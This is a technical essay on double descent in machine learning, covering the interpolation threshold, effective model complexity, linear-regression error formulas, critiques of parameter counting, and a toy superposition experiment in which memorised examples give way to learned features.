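# Double descent and the interpolation threshold as tests of whether model capacity shapes what neural networks represent

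## What double descent is, and three explanations of learned structure

Double descent is a pattern in a machine-learning model's error on new data. As the model grows, its error falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, then falls again. Researchers call this point the interpolation threshold. The same pattern can appear when they keep the model fixed and vary the number of training examples or the length of training.

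People who study what networks represent internally care about double descent because, in several small networks, the contents of the hidden layer change near the peak in error. As the amount of data grows, the layer switches from storing individual training examples to storing properties that many examples share. Nobody has settled what causes the switch. Model size, the data and the course of training are all candidates, and each can also move the peak.

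### Error, memorisation and features

A model's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong after training. Its test error is the share it gets wrong among examples outside the training set. Suppose a network learns to read digits from 4,000 images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. If it then misreads 40 of those images and 500 of 10,000 others, its training error is 1% and its test error is 5%. When the outputs are numbers or probabilities, researchers instead use a loss, such as the squared distance between output and target, and compare training loss with test loss.

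A language model's correct answer doesn't show whether the model memorised it or worked it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training text includes the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer. If the model later answers correctly, it may have stored the digits (memorisation), which helps with no other question, or learned to multiply (generalisation), which helps with many. The paper measures memorisation in bits, as how much shorter a description of the training example becomes when the trained model is available, beyond the saving that a reference model of the general process already provides.

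A hidden representation is the pattern of activations that a network produces for an input. For example, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units turns a 784-pixel image of a digit into 50 numbers, which are the digit's representation. A feature is a property that recurs across inputs and that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of those activations. In word embeddings, where each word becomes a list of numbers, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", so one direction seems to stand for gender. This definition of a feature is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any of them.

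Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two hidden dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it could keep all five, spread around the plane like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so they interfere: switching one feature on also produces about 31% of a full signal along each neighbour's direction. The network's output step can filter out small false signals, and if features are rare enough, the remaining interference causes less error than leaving three features out.

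This arrangement can store individual training examples as well as features, giving each example its own direction. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) found in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that a toy network of the same kind stored examples this way when its training set was small.

### The U-shaped curve and its second half

In the classical statistical view, test error falls once as a model gains parameters and then rises, forming a U. A model with too few parameters underfits because it cannot express the structure in the data, so it does badly on both training and test examples. A model with too many overfits by learning accidents of the training sample that do not recur. Practitioners therefore look for the model size at the bottom of the U. The standard textbook corollary was that a model with zero training error will usually generalise poorly.

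Practitioners routinely trained large neural networks to near-zero training error and still got good test results, which the U-shaped curve did not predict. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that the U is the left-hand part of a longer curve. Below the interpolation threshold, a model is underparameterised, meaning it cannot fit its training data exactly, and the bias-variance trade-off holds. Above the threshold, the model is overparameterised and test error falls again, often below the lowest point of the U.

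Their cleanest case used random Fourier features, a kind of two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the output weights are trained. With 10,000 MNIST images, the test error peaked at 10,000 random features, where the model could not classify new digits at all. They also trained an ordinary network with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images in ten classes. Its threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, the number of images times the number of outputs, or roughly 50 hidden units.

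That figure can vary. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, repeated the experiment on 4,000 MNIST images and found training error near zero at about 15 hidden units, or some 12,000 parameters. The difference is probably due largely to how fit is measured. Belkin and colleagues used squared loss, which reaches zero only if all ten outputs have the right value for every image, whereas a correct classification needs only the right output to be the largest. A claim that a model can fit its training data should therefore specify the measure of fit and the training used.

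The double descent curve is older than deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it at least to the physicist Manfred Opper's work three decades earlier, and notes that linear models show it too.

### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, took the idea to modern networks and replaced the parameter count with a quantity that also depends on training. Take a training procedure T, which includes the architecture, the optimiser and the number of steps. Its effective model complexity on a data distribution D is the largest number of samples that it can fit almost perfectly, on average:

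EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n samples from D ≤ ε }

They set ε at 0.1. If a network trained for ten passes through the data can correctly classify 90% of 20,000 training images, but can't reach 90% on a larger set, its effective complexity is 20,000. Training the same network for longer raises its effective complexity without adding parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesize that when effective complexity is well below or well above n, the actual size of the training set, any change that increases effective complexity should lower test error. When the two are close, such a change may help or hurt. They admit that the hypothesis is informal. They have no principled way to choose ε, no definition of "well below", and no account of how wide the interval around n is.

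They produced three forms of double descent by varying effective complexity or n so that one passed the other. The model-wise form comes from changing the network's size. In their main example, they trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They varied the width, meaning the number of filters in the first stage, from 1 to the standard 64, with the later stages growing in proportion. They replaced 15% of the training labels with wrong ones (label noise) and trained every network for 4,000 passes through the data, with five repeats. Test error fell as width increased, rose around the widths just large enough to fit the noisy labels, then fell again towards width 64.

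In *Reproducing deep double descent*, a small student replication, stpn tested seven widths with 10% label noise. Widths 8 and 16 did worse than width 4, and width 64 did best. The exercise is weak evidence on its own, but its results agree with the original.

Epoch-wise double descent appears when one network trains for longer (an epoch is one pass through the data). The test error of a large enough ResNet18 trained with 20% label noise fell, rose as its training error approached zero, and then fell again. The test error of a medium-sized one, which could barely fit the data by the end of training, only fell and then rose, so stopping early worked best for it.

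The sample-wise form is the odd one because more training data can make a model perform worse. A larger training set needs a larger model to fit it, so the peak moves towards larger models, and a model that was past the peak can end up at it. For translation networks of certain sizes, going from 4,000 to 18,000 training samples increased test loss.

The peak does not always appear. Without label noise, ResNet18 showed a plateau instead of a peak on CIFAR-10, but it did show a peak on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that practices like this may be why scaling studies of language models generally do not show double descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the second descent as proof that larger models always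 generalise better. Theorists can derive the peak exactly for linear models, where the estimate becomes extremely sensitive to noise near the threshold. Deep networks still lack a complete theory, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026).

Effective model complexity locates the peak well but does little to explain it. Experimenters measure it by training on more and more samples until the model can no longer fit them, so its value depends on the architecture, the labels, the optimiser and the training time together. When the peak moves, the measure doesn't show which of these was responsible.

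### Three explanations and what they predict

Error curves do not show what a hidden layer has learned, since the random-feature model's curve has a sharp peak even though its hidden layer never learns anything. But some evidence suggests that hidden layers in trained classifiers behave unusually near the threshold. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same network from different random starting weights and checked whether images that were neighbours in one copy's hidden layer were also neighbours in another's. With label noise, the mismatch between copies followed its own double descent curve as the networks got wider.

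If a hidden layer switches from storing examples to storing shared features at some number of training examples, n*, what determines n*?

The capacity explanation starts from storage. A network can hold a limited number of bits. While the training set fits within the limit, the network can lower its loss by storing examples one at a time. Once the set no longer fits, the same parameters have to serve several examples, and the way to do that is to represent what those examples have in common. Morris and colleagues put the limit for small GPT-style language models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and they offer this forced sharing as one theory of the double descent they observe. With P parameters and b bits of information in each example, the change should come at

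n* = 3.6 P / b

Each of their random training strings has 64 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model with one million parameters would be full after about 5,100 such strings, and one with two million after about 10,200. Random strings have no common patterns to learn, so they show only where storage runs out. With ordinary text, the model should start sharing information between examples at that point. This change should occur at a constant ratio of stored information to capacity. For a fixed dataset, it should appear at one particular width, and a larger dataset should move it to a proportionately larger capacity.

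On the data explanation the limit lies in the sample. A feature that has turned up once cannot be told apart from the example that contained it. After it has appeared several times, in different company each time, a learner can separate it from the rest. If the feature occurs in a share f of examples and k sightings are enough, then

n* = k / f

and the width of the network does not come into it. With ten sightings and a feature present in one example in a thousand, n* is 10,000, whether the network has two hidden units or two hundred. Henighan and colleagues proposed a hypothesis of this kind, alongside one about the limits of storage, when Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, asked them what sets the scale at which their toy network begins to learn features.

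The training explanation starts from the fact that many settings of the weights can fit the same data about equally well. Which one a network ends up with depends on the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. So n* should move when these change, even if the architecture and the data do not. Nakkiran and colleagues have already shown something similar for the peak in test error. Longer training raises effective complexity, so a smaller network can reach the threshold, and varying only the weight decay produced a similar curve in preliminary runs. They also found that data augmentation, which trains on shifted and mirrored copies of each image, moves the peak towards larger networks, though this could equally be classed as an effect of the data.

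Longer training can lead a network to generalise or to memorise. Small networks learning arithmetic sometimes fit every training example first and generalise much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can instead generalise first and copy their training images only late in training. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that in most practical cases training ends before this copying begins, because theory predicts that the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Someone who examined such a model only at the end of an ordinary run might attribute its generalisation to the data or the model's limited size, when the actual cause was that training stopped early.

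### Why the experiment needs two axes

Suppose a network of fixed architecture is trained on larger and larger samples, and its hidden layer changes at 10,000 examples. Both the capacity explanation and the data explanation can fit this result, because each formula has a free constant and a single crossing is just enough to set it. The constant is the number of bits per parameter in the capacity explanation and the number of sightings in the data explanation.

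Under the capacity explanation, shrinking the network while the data stay fixed is equivalent to enlarging the dataset, because both raise the ratio of data to capacity. If the learned structure changed with width, that would count against the pure form of the data explanation. It would not rule out the training explanation, because a wider network usually gets closer to a perfect fit in the same number of steps, so width and progress through training vary together.

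Changing how rare the features are also does little to distinguish the data explanation from the capacity explanation. If every feature becomes half as common, n* should double under the data explanation. It should grow by nearly the same factor under the capacity explanation, because an example with half as many active features carries roughly half as many bits.

In a two-way sweep, the experimenter trains a network at every combination of model size and sample size, then maps the boundary between the two kinds of representation. The three explanations make different predictions about this map. To test the effect of training, the experimenter repeats the whole grid with a different optimiser, weight decay or number of steps.

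| Explanation | Model capacity doubles, same kind of data | Only the training procedure changes |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | n* doubles | n* stays, if training runs long enough to fill the model |
| Data | n* stays | n* stays |
| Training | No fixed prediction | n* moves |

Nakkiran and colleagues made such a map for test error, using five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. They found a ridge of high error along the interpolation threshold. In a random-feature model, the ridge followed the line where the number of samples equals the number of features. These maps locate the peak in error well, but they don't show what the trained hidden layers contain.

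A grid can also show more than one boundary. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained one-layer transformers, the architecture behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They used hidden widths from 32 to 64 and training sets of 2,000 to 4,000 sums, with 11 random starts per combination. In a separate test with random labels, wider networks could memorise more sums, so the boundary for memorisation rises with width. The boundary for generalisation falls, because wider networks needed fewer examples to generalise. Width 64 reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen sums with 3,000 training examples, while width 32 needed 4,000. When the training set is small enough, increasing the width crosses both boundaries. The network first generalises a little, then only memorises, then generalises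 well, which is model-wise double descent.

A boundary that falls with width fits neither the capacity formula nor the data formula. Huang and colleagues attribute it to training, because weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights, and memorising requires larger weights as the number of examples grows. However, their evidence is accuracy on unseen sums, and they did not inspect the hidden layers. The trend is reversed in diffusion models, where *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that networks with more parameters need larger training sets before they stop copying and start to generalise, as the capacity explanation predicts. The two results may not conflict, because the networks in the arithmetic task could still memorise every example when they began to generalise, whereas the diffusion result concerns the point at which memorising stops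 being possible.

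## Why test error peaks at the interpolation threshold even when features are fixed

Test error peaks at the interpolation threshold even in linear regression, which has no hidden layer and so cannot switch from storing examples to storing features. The peak has an exact formula.

### The peak in linear regression

Suppose each example has p features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Its label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance s². The true weights form a vector β with squared length r². A learner receives n examples and looks for weights that reproduce their labels.

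When p is smaller than n, the learner takes the weights with the smallest squared error on the training labels (least squares). When p is larger than n, infinitely many choices of weights fit every label exactly, and the learner takes the shortest weight vector among them (the minimum-norm solution). Gradient descent from zero reaches the same solution, so this setup is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary training.

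The excess error is the expected squared error on a new example, minus the noise variance s² that no predictor can avoid. With independent features of variance one, it equals the expected squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones.

Write the training inputs as a matrix X with n rows and p columns, and the label noise as a vector e. Below the threshold, the learned weights are β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe. The noise is the only source of error, and the excess error is s² times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. Each diagonal entry belongs to one feature. Its reciprocal is the squared length of whatever remains of that feature's column once the other p − 1 columns have explained as much of it as they can. The remainder has n − p + 1 dimensions to vary in, so its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom, and the average of one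 over that length is 1/(n − p − 1). Adding up the p features gives

excess error = s² p / (n − p − 1), for p < n − 1

Above the threshold there are two sources of error. The n training inputs span only n of the p dimensions, in a random orientation, so on average they capture a share n/p of the squared length of β and miss the rest. The noise calculation is the same as before with n and p exchanged. Together,

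excess error = r² (1 − n/p) + s² n / (p − n − 1), for p > n + 1

These formulas are a special case of a theorem in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019), which covers learners that use any subset of the relevant features. The expected error is infinite for p from n − 1 to n + 1. Any one training set still gives a finite error, but training sets that give very large errors are common enough that the average diverges.

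With 100 examples and r² = s² = 1, the formulas give the following values.

| Features (p) | Error from noise | Error from missed signal | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 98 | 98.0 | 0 | 98.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

A predictor that always outputs zero has an excess error of r², which is 1 here. So the second descent in this example only brings the model's error back down to that of a predictor that has learned nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that very wide models approach this level whatever the signal-to-noise ratio. With less noise, the error can be lower at intermediate widths. If s² is 0.1, the excess error is 0.60 at 200 features and rises to 0.91 at 1,000.

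The rows of the table are slightly different problems, because each spreads the same total signal over more features than the last. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also analyzed a fixed problem with 100 relevant features, of which the learner uses p chosen at random. For 40 examples, r² = 1 and s² = 0.04, the total error is 1.04 with no features, 25.7 with 38, and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is the best one. If the learner instead knows which features matter most and adds them in that order, the error still peaks at the threshold, but the best model lies below it.

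### Small singular values

A case with two training examples, whose features are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), shows where the peak comes from. The true label is the first feature, so both labels should be 1, but noise has changed the second to 1.2. The only weights that fit both labels are 1 and 2, because a difference of 0.1 in the second feature has to account for a difference of 0.2 in the labels. For a new example with features (1, 1), these weights give a prediction of 3, when the right answer is 1.

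If we add a third, irrelevant feature, equal to 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, many weight vectors fit both labels. The shortest one puts about 0.2 on the third feature and 0.02 on the second. It predicts about 1.22 for a new example (1, 1, 1). The model still fits the wrong label exactly, but its error on the new example is about a ninth of what it was with two features.

*Double Descent Demystified*, a tutorial on linear regression, gives the general version. Any matrix of training inputs splits into directions at right angles to one another, and each direction has a singular value σ that measures how much the training inputs vary along it. The noise part of the prediction error on a new input is a sum over these directions:

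Σ (1/σ) × (new input along this direction) × (training residuals along the matching pattern)

The residuals are the errors that even the best possible linear model would make on the training labels. The test error becomes very large only if the training inputs vary little along some direction, the new input has a sizeable component along that direction, and the residuals line up with it. In the two-example case, this direction is roughly the second feature.

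The tutorial tests each condition by removing it, using a synthetic dataset and real data on Californian housing, diabetes and life expectancy. Deleting singular values below a cutoff shrank or removed the peak, as did projecting the test inputs onto the directions where the training inputs vary most. Replacing the labels with the best linear model's predictions, which leaves no residuals, also removed the peak.

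Small singular values are most likely when n is close to p. Each training example adds a new direction only to the extent that it differs from all combinations of the earlier ones. As n approaches p, the earlier examples span most of the feature space, so the last few tend to add directions along which the data vary very little. Once n passes p, further examples add variation along the existing directions, and the smallest singular values grow. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) shows that in least squares, the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance (the smallest singular value squared, up to scaling) controls the excess error of gradient descent in the same way.

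Test error can peak even when the labels contain no random noise, because a linear model also leaves residuals when the true relationship is curved or when the data lack a relevant feature.

In all of these cases, training sets the weights on the features but doesn't change the features themselves. As in the random-feature model, the peak appears without any change in representation, so a peak alone is not evidence that the representation changed. Nor is it evidence against a change. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that deep networks learn features, a process the linear formula leaves out.

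*Double Descent Demystified* describes overparameterised linear regression as a form of representation learning because the model in effect projects each new input onto the span of the training inputs before applying its weights. This projection occurs because there are fewer examples than dimensions, and it depends on the training inputs but not their labels. It sets in gradually, keeping on average 91% of an input's squared length at p = 110 and 50% at p = 200. This is different from a hidden layer learning new features, so the paper's description is consistent with the features being fixed.

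A trained network's test error might still peak because its learned features vary little in some directions. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* conjectures that model size is linked to the double descent curve through the smallest positive eigenvalue of the features at intermediate layers. It adds that this eigenvalue may be less closely related to model size in neural networks than in least squares.

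### Two ways past the peak

The same formulas apply when the model stays fixed and the dataset grows. The values below are for 100 features and r² = s² = 1.

| Examples (n) | Training error | Excess error on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.1 |
| 98 | 0 | 98.0 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The curve has nearly the same shape as before, but it ends on the opposite side of the interpolation threshold. On a plot of model size against data size, test error peaks along the line where data size n equals model size p. Enlarging the model crosses this line into the overparameterised region, where the model still fits every training label. Adding data crosses it in the other direction, into the underparameterised region, where an exact fit is no longer possible.

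People sometimes summarise double descent as memorising before the peak and generalising after it. This summary matches what happens as training examples are added. With 50 examples the model fits all of the noise in its labels, and with 1,000 it fits only a tenth of the noise variance, so its training error rises to 0.90.

On the model path the order is reversed, and the model memorises more noise after the threshold than before it. With 100 examples, a model with 50 features fits half of the noise variance, while models with 200 or 1,000 features fit all of it. Test error still falls as features are added past the threshold, because the minimum-norm solution spreads the memorised noise over many directions, so it has little effect on predictions for new inputs. The toy networks whose hidden layer switches from storing examples to storing features do so as the dataset grows. They are therefore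 on the data path, and their behaviour can't be assumed to apply to the second descent that Nakkiran and colleagues saw when they widened an image classifier.

d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, mapped test loss over the whole plane. They did it analytically for a network with random, fixed features, and by experiment for a network with three layers of weights learning to imitate another network on inputs with 196 dimensions. Both maps have a ridge where the number of examples equals, or roughly equals, the number of parameters. When the noise was stronger than the signal, a second ridge appeared where the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions. At that point the model can still have many more parameters than examples. Adding data to a fixed model then leads over two peaks.

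In the analysis of the fixed-feature network, the two ridges have different causes. The ridge at the input dimension comes only from fitting label noise. The ridge at the parameter count also comes from the random draw of the first layer, so it survives when the labels are clean. Weight decay and averaging over several random starts suppress the ridge at the parameter count but have little effect on the other. Since the fixed-feature network has both ridges, finding two peaks would be no better evidence of a change in representation than finding one.

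### What counts as a parameter

A raw parameter count can be very misleading. For example, d'Ascoli and colleagues point out that a network without nonlinear activations has only as many independent parameters as input dimensions, however many parameters it has in total, and that this smaller number determines its interpolation threshold. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) take this objection much further in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. They re-examined the non-neural experiments in the 2018 paper that made double descent well known, and argue that the second descent in each comes from a change in how the experimenters added parameters.

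Decision trees are the clearest case. A tree sorts examples into leaves and predicts the average label in each leaf. The 2018 experiment, on 10,000 MNIST images, began by adding leaves to a single tree. Once the tree could grow no further, the only way to add parameters was to average several full-grown trees. Test error either keeps falling or follows a U-shape as leaves are added, and it keeps falling as trees are added. These two curves look like double descent when plotted end to end on one axis. When Curth and colleagues began averaging at an earlier point, the peak moved or disappeared. They found the same construction in an experiment on boosting, which trains trees in sequence to correct one another's errors.

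Curth and colleagues prove that linear regression also has a switch between two ways of adding parameters, though it is hidden. When the number of features p exceeds the number of training examples n, the minimum-norm fit is identical to ordinary least squares on n combinations of the original features, computed without using the labels. Past the threshold, the number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at n, and extra raw features only improve the combinations. Curth and colleagues moved the peak by fitting fewer than n combinations and then adding raw features. They produced several peaks by alternating between adding combinations and adding raw features. Some of their second descents occurred in models that never fit the training data exactly.

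This seems decisive for trees and boosting, but I would make a weaker claim for regression if the question is what determines the peak in ordinary training.

Keeping only the leading combinations discards the directions with small singular values, which is one of the ways *Double Descent Demystified* removed the peak. Both sets of experiments therefore support the same explanation of the peak. But the minimum-norm solution uses all n directions, so under ordinary training the switch happens at p = n without the experimenter choosing it.

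Curth and colleagues also propose a better horizontal axis. All of the methods they study predict a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights w₁ to wₙ that depend on the new input. They define

effective parameters = n × average over inputs of (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

Averaging the labels of the 5 nearest neighbours among 100 examples gives each label a weight of 1/5, which amounts to 20 effective parameters. Using only the nearest neighbour gives 100. When a model that fits its training data exactly predicts a training example, it puts all the weight on that example's own label, so its effective parameter count stays at n, the number of training examples. On new inputs, the count can fall as the model grows. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective parameter count for new inputs, the double descent curves for trees, boosting and regression became U-shaped.

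In the regression with 100 examples, the measure is 102 at 50 features, 9,800 at 98, 101 at 200 and 11 at 1,000. These values are 100 times the entries in the table's noise column because the measure is defined from the variance of the predictions. The folding is therefore less surprising, since the new axis already contains one component of the error on the vertical axis. It leaves out the other component, the error from missing signal. The models with 50 and 200 features have almost the same number of effective parameters, but their excess errors are 1.02 and 1.51 because the larger model misses half of the signal.

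Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, make a related criticism. They describe the measure as suited to linear smoothers (methods whose weights do not depend on the labels) and as capturing variance alone. Their alternative works for any predictor. It takes the gap between a model's test error and its training error, and asks how many features d an ordinary least-squares fit would need to have the same gap, which for least squares is

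s² (d/n + d/(n − d − 1))

In the same example, models with 110, 200 and 1,000 features that train on pure noise are equivalent to 91, 58 and 41 features, respectively. A second version of the measure also counts the missed signal. It raises the 200-feature model to 64 and leaves the 50-feature model at 50, so it separates the two models that effective parameters could not. The largest model has 11 effective parameters but is equivalent to 41 features, so the measures differ in size, but complexity falls after the threshold by both.

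*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that effective dimensionality, a third possible explanation for the peak, rises up to the threshold and then falls. Curth and colleagues reply that this kind of measure does not fall past the threshold in linear regression, so it cannot explain the peak there.

Double descent depends on the choice of test inputs as well as the choice of axis. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) shows that it appears only in the error on new inputs. If the test reuses the training inputs with freshly drawn labels, as classical statistics often did, the error is flat beyond the threshold. With 98 features and 100 examples, the excess error is 0.98 on the training inputs and 98 on new ones.

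Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, and it is an open question whether these networks also mix several ways of adding parameters. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* warns that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models generally. This warning applies to any version of the capacity explanation that predicts a change at a fixed ratio of examples to parameters. In the regression example, going from 200 to 1,000 parameters does not let the model store any more about its 100 examples.

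### The peak as a phase transition

The formulas so far describe the end of training. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, work out how a linear model reaches that point from any starting weights under stochastic gradient descent. They use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces a huge number of interacting weights with one typical weight and a random force representing the others. The theory is exact when n and p are very large and their ratio α = p/n is fixed.

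Li and Goldenfeld treat the peak in test error as a phase transition, an abrupt change in collective behaviour at a critical value, like water freezing. This idea is not new. Huang and Deng list the interpolation threshold as a transition point where the variance of the estimate diverges. Li and Goldenfeld's contribution concerns training time and the starting weights.

Near the threshold, the time the test error takes to settle grows as 1/(1 − α)². A model with 98 features per 100 examples takes about 25 times as long as one with 90. Exactly at the threshold, the error keeps growing with the square root of training time. The height of the peak therefore depends on when training stops. This agrees with d'Ascoli and colleagues' explanation that the ridge at the parameter count appears late because gradient descent learns thin directions slowly.

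Below the threshold, the final weights do not depend on where training began. Above it, the data do not constrain p − n of the directions, so the weights permanently keep their starting values in those directions. This is the "broken ergodicity" in the paper's title. The share of directions affected is (α − 1)/α, which is half at 200 features and nine tenths at 1,000. Li and Goldenfeld argue that this memory of the starting weights limits how much noise the model fits, and so leads to good generalisation in large models. Their formula only partly supports this, because the memory also adds error. If the starting weights are random with the same squared length as the true ones, the excess error at 1,000 features is about 1.9, compared with 1.0 when training starts from zero.

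Weight decay smooths the peak in test error. For a weak penalty of strength λ, the peak's height is proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the penalty halves the height, and the peak shifts slightly towards smaller models. Simulations with 10,000 examples matched these predictions. The best choice of penalty can remove the peak entirely, and *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) also notes that optimal regularisation mitigates double descent.

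Under the training explanation, varying these settings should shift the point at which the representation changes. But varying them also alters the test-error curve in linear regression, which has no learned representation to change, so a peak that shifts or shrinks is not by itself evidence about the hidden layer.

Li and Goldenfeld expect similar scaling laws to hold across network architectures, perhaps with different exponents. They have solved only linear regression and suggest testing networks with random fixed features next.

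## The toy experiment in which stored examples give way to features

To find out whether a hidden layer changes at the peak in test error, an experimenter has to know the features and be able to inspect everything the layer stores. This is very hard in an image classifier. Henighan and colleagues made it easy by generating their data from a known list of features and giving most of their networks only two hidden units, so every stored item is a point in a plane.

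### The network and its data

Each input x is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S = 0.999 (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so each example has about ten active (nonzero) features. Henighan and colleagues then rescale every example so that its squared values add up to 1.

The network is the one that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, which they call the ReLU output model. It compresses the input into m hidden numbers and then tries to recover it:

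h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W has m rows and 10,000 columns, and column k is the direction that represents feature k in the hidden layer. The transpose of W decodes the hidden layer. The vector b holds one bias per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With m = 2, the network has 20,000 weights and 10,000 biases. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between x and x′, averaged over the examples.

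Elhage and colleagues gave their networks an unlimited supply of fresh examples, so overfitting could not occur. Henighan and colleagues instead trained each network on a fixed set of T examples and varied T between networks. Each network received 50,000 updates with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and every update used the whole training set. The learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 updates and then fell gradually to zero. The weight decay of 0.01 was light. In the usual implementation of AdamW, it alone would leave a weight at 78% of its starting value by the end of the run.

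Several of these choices make memorisation easier. When features are this rare, two examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, and the rescaling gives all examples the same length. Henighan and colleagues say they chose the task to show the effect in its most extreme form, and that producing it took careful tuning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a hidden layer can switch from storing examples to representing features, but weak evidence about how often this happens elsewhere.

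### How two hidden units can store many examples

For small training sets, the columns of W form a messy scatter when plotted as points, but the hidden vectors of the training examples, h = Wx, form a regular polygon with T corners. Each example has its own direction, which Henighan and colleagues call a data-point feature.

Feature values are never negative, so two examples at right angles share no active features. A network can store five such examples by placing their hidden vectors at the corners of a regular pentagon with a squared radius of 1.447. When the network receives one example, the decoder outputs that example's features at 1.447 times their correct values. The neighbouring corners are 72° away, and the cosine of 72° is 0.309, so the features of the two neighbouring examples come out at 0.447 times their values. The two far corners give negative numbers, which the ReLU removes.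 If each feature's bias subtracts 0.447 times its value, the network reproduces the input example exactly and sets all other features to zero.

For T examples, the squared radius has to be

r² = 1 / (1 − cos(360°/T))

| Examples (T) | Angle between neighbours | Response for the right example | Response for its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | 1.447 | 0.447 |
| 30 | 12° | 45.8 | 44.8 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 507 | 506 |
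| 700 | 0.51° | 24,824 | 24,823 |

Henighan and colleagues point out that, with unlimited numerical precision, this method can store any number of examples that are at right angles to each other and of equal length, so having only two hidden units does not by itself limit storage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that a layer's finite width limits how many messages it can hold only if the range and precision of its numbers are also fixed. A larger polygon requires larger weights and biases, and enough precision to distinguish 507 from 506.

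Memorised examples are well suited to superposition because only one is ever present at a time. Ordinary features can be active together, and Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem this causes with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A ReLU decoder recovers each feature exactly when it is active alone. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. Data-point features avoid this problem, at least for the training examples, because each input is a single example.

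*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) derives a related result for a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from its inputs. When this network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, and the examples are well separated, its weight columns store the examples, and each example activates almost only its own hidden unit. The paper confirms this with a network trained on five photographs of faces. The autoencoder does not need superposition because it has a hidden unit for every example, whereas the toy network stores dozens of examples in two units.

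To follow the change from examples to features, Henighan and colleagues use the dimensionality of an example, meaning the share of a hidden dimension that it has to itself. For example i with hidden vector h_i, it is

D_i = |h_i|² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

where ĥ_i is the vector of length 1 that points the same way as h_i. The sum runs over all training examples, including example i, and adds up how strongly each of them points along that direction. On a regular polygon of radius r, the numerator is r². An example at angle θ from example i adds r² cos²θ to the sum, and cos²θ averages ½ over the corners. The sum is therefore r²T/2, and

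D_i = 2/T = m/T

The radius cancels, so each of five examples has a dimensionality of 0.4 however long the vectors are. A feature's dimensionality has the same formula, with the columns of W in place of the hidden vectors. Elhage and colleagues give values of ½ for each of two features pointing in opposite directions, 2/5 for a feature in a pentagon, and 0 for a feature the network has not learned.

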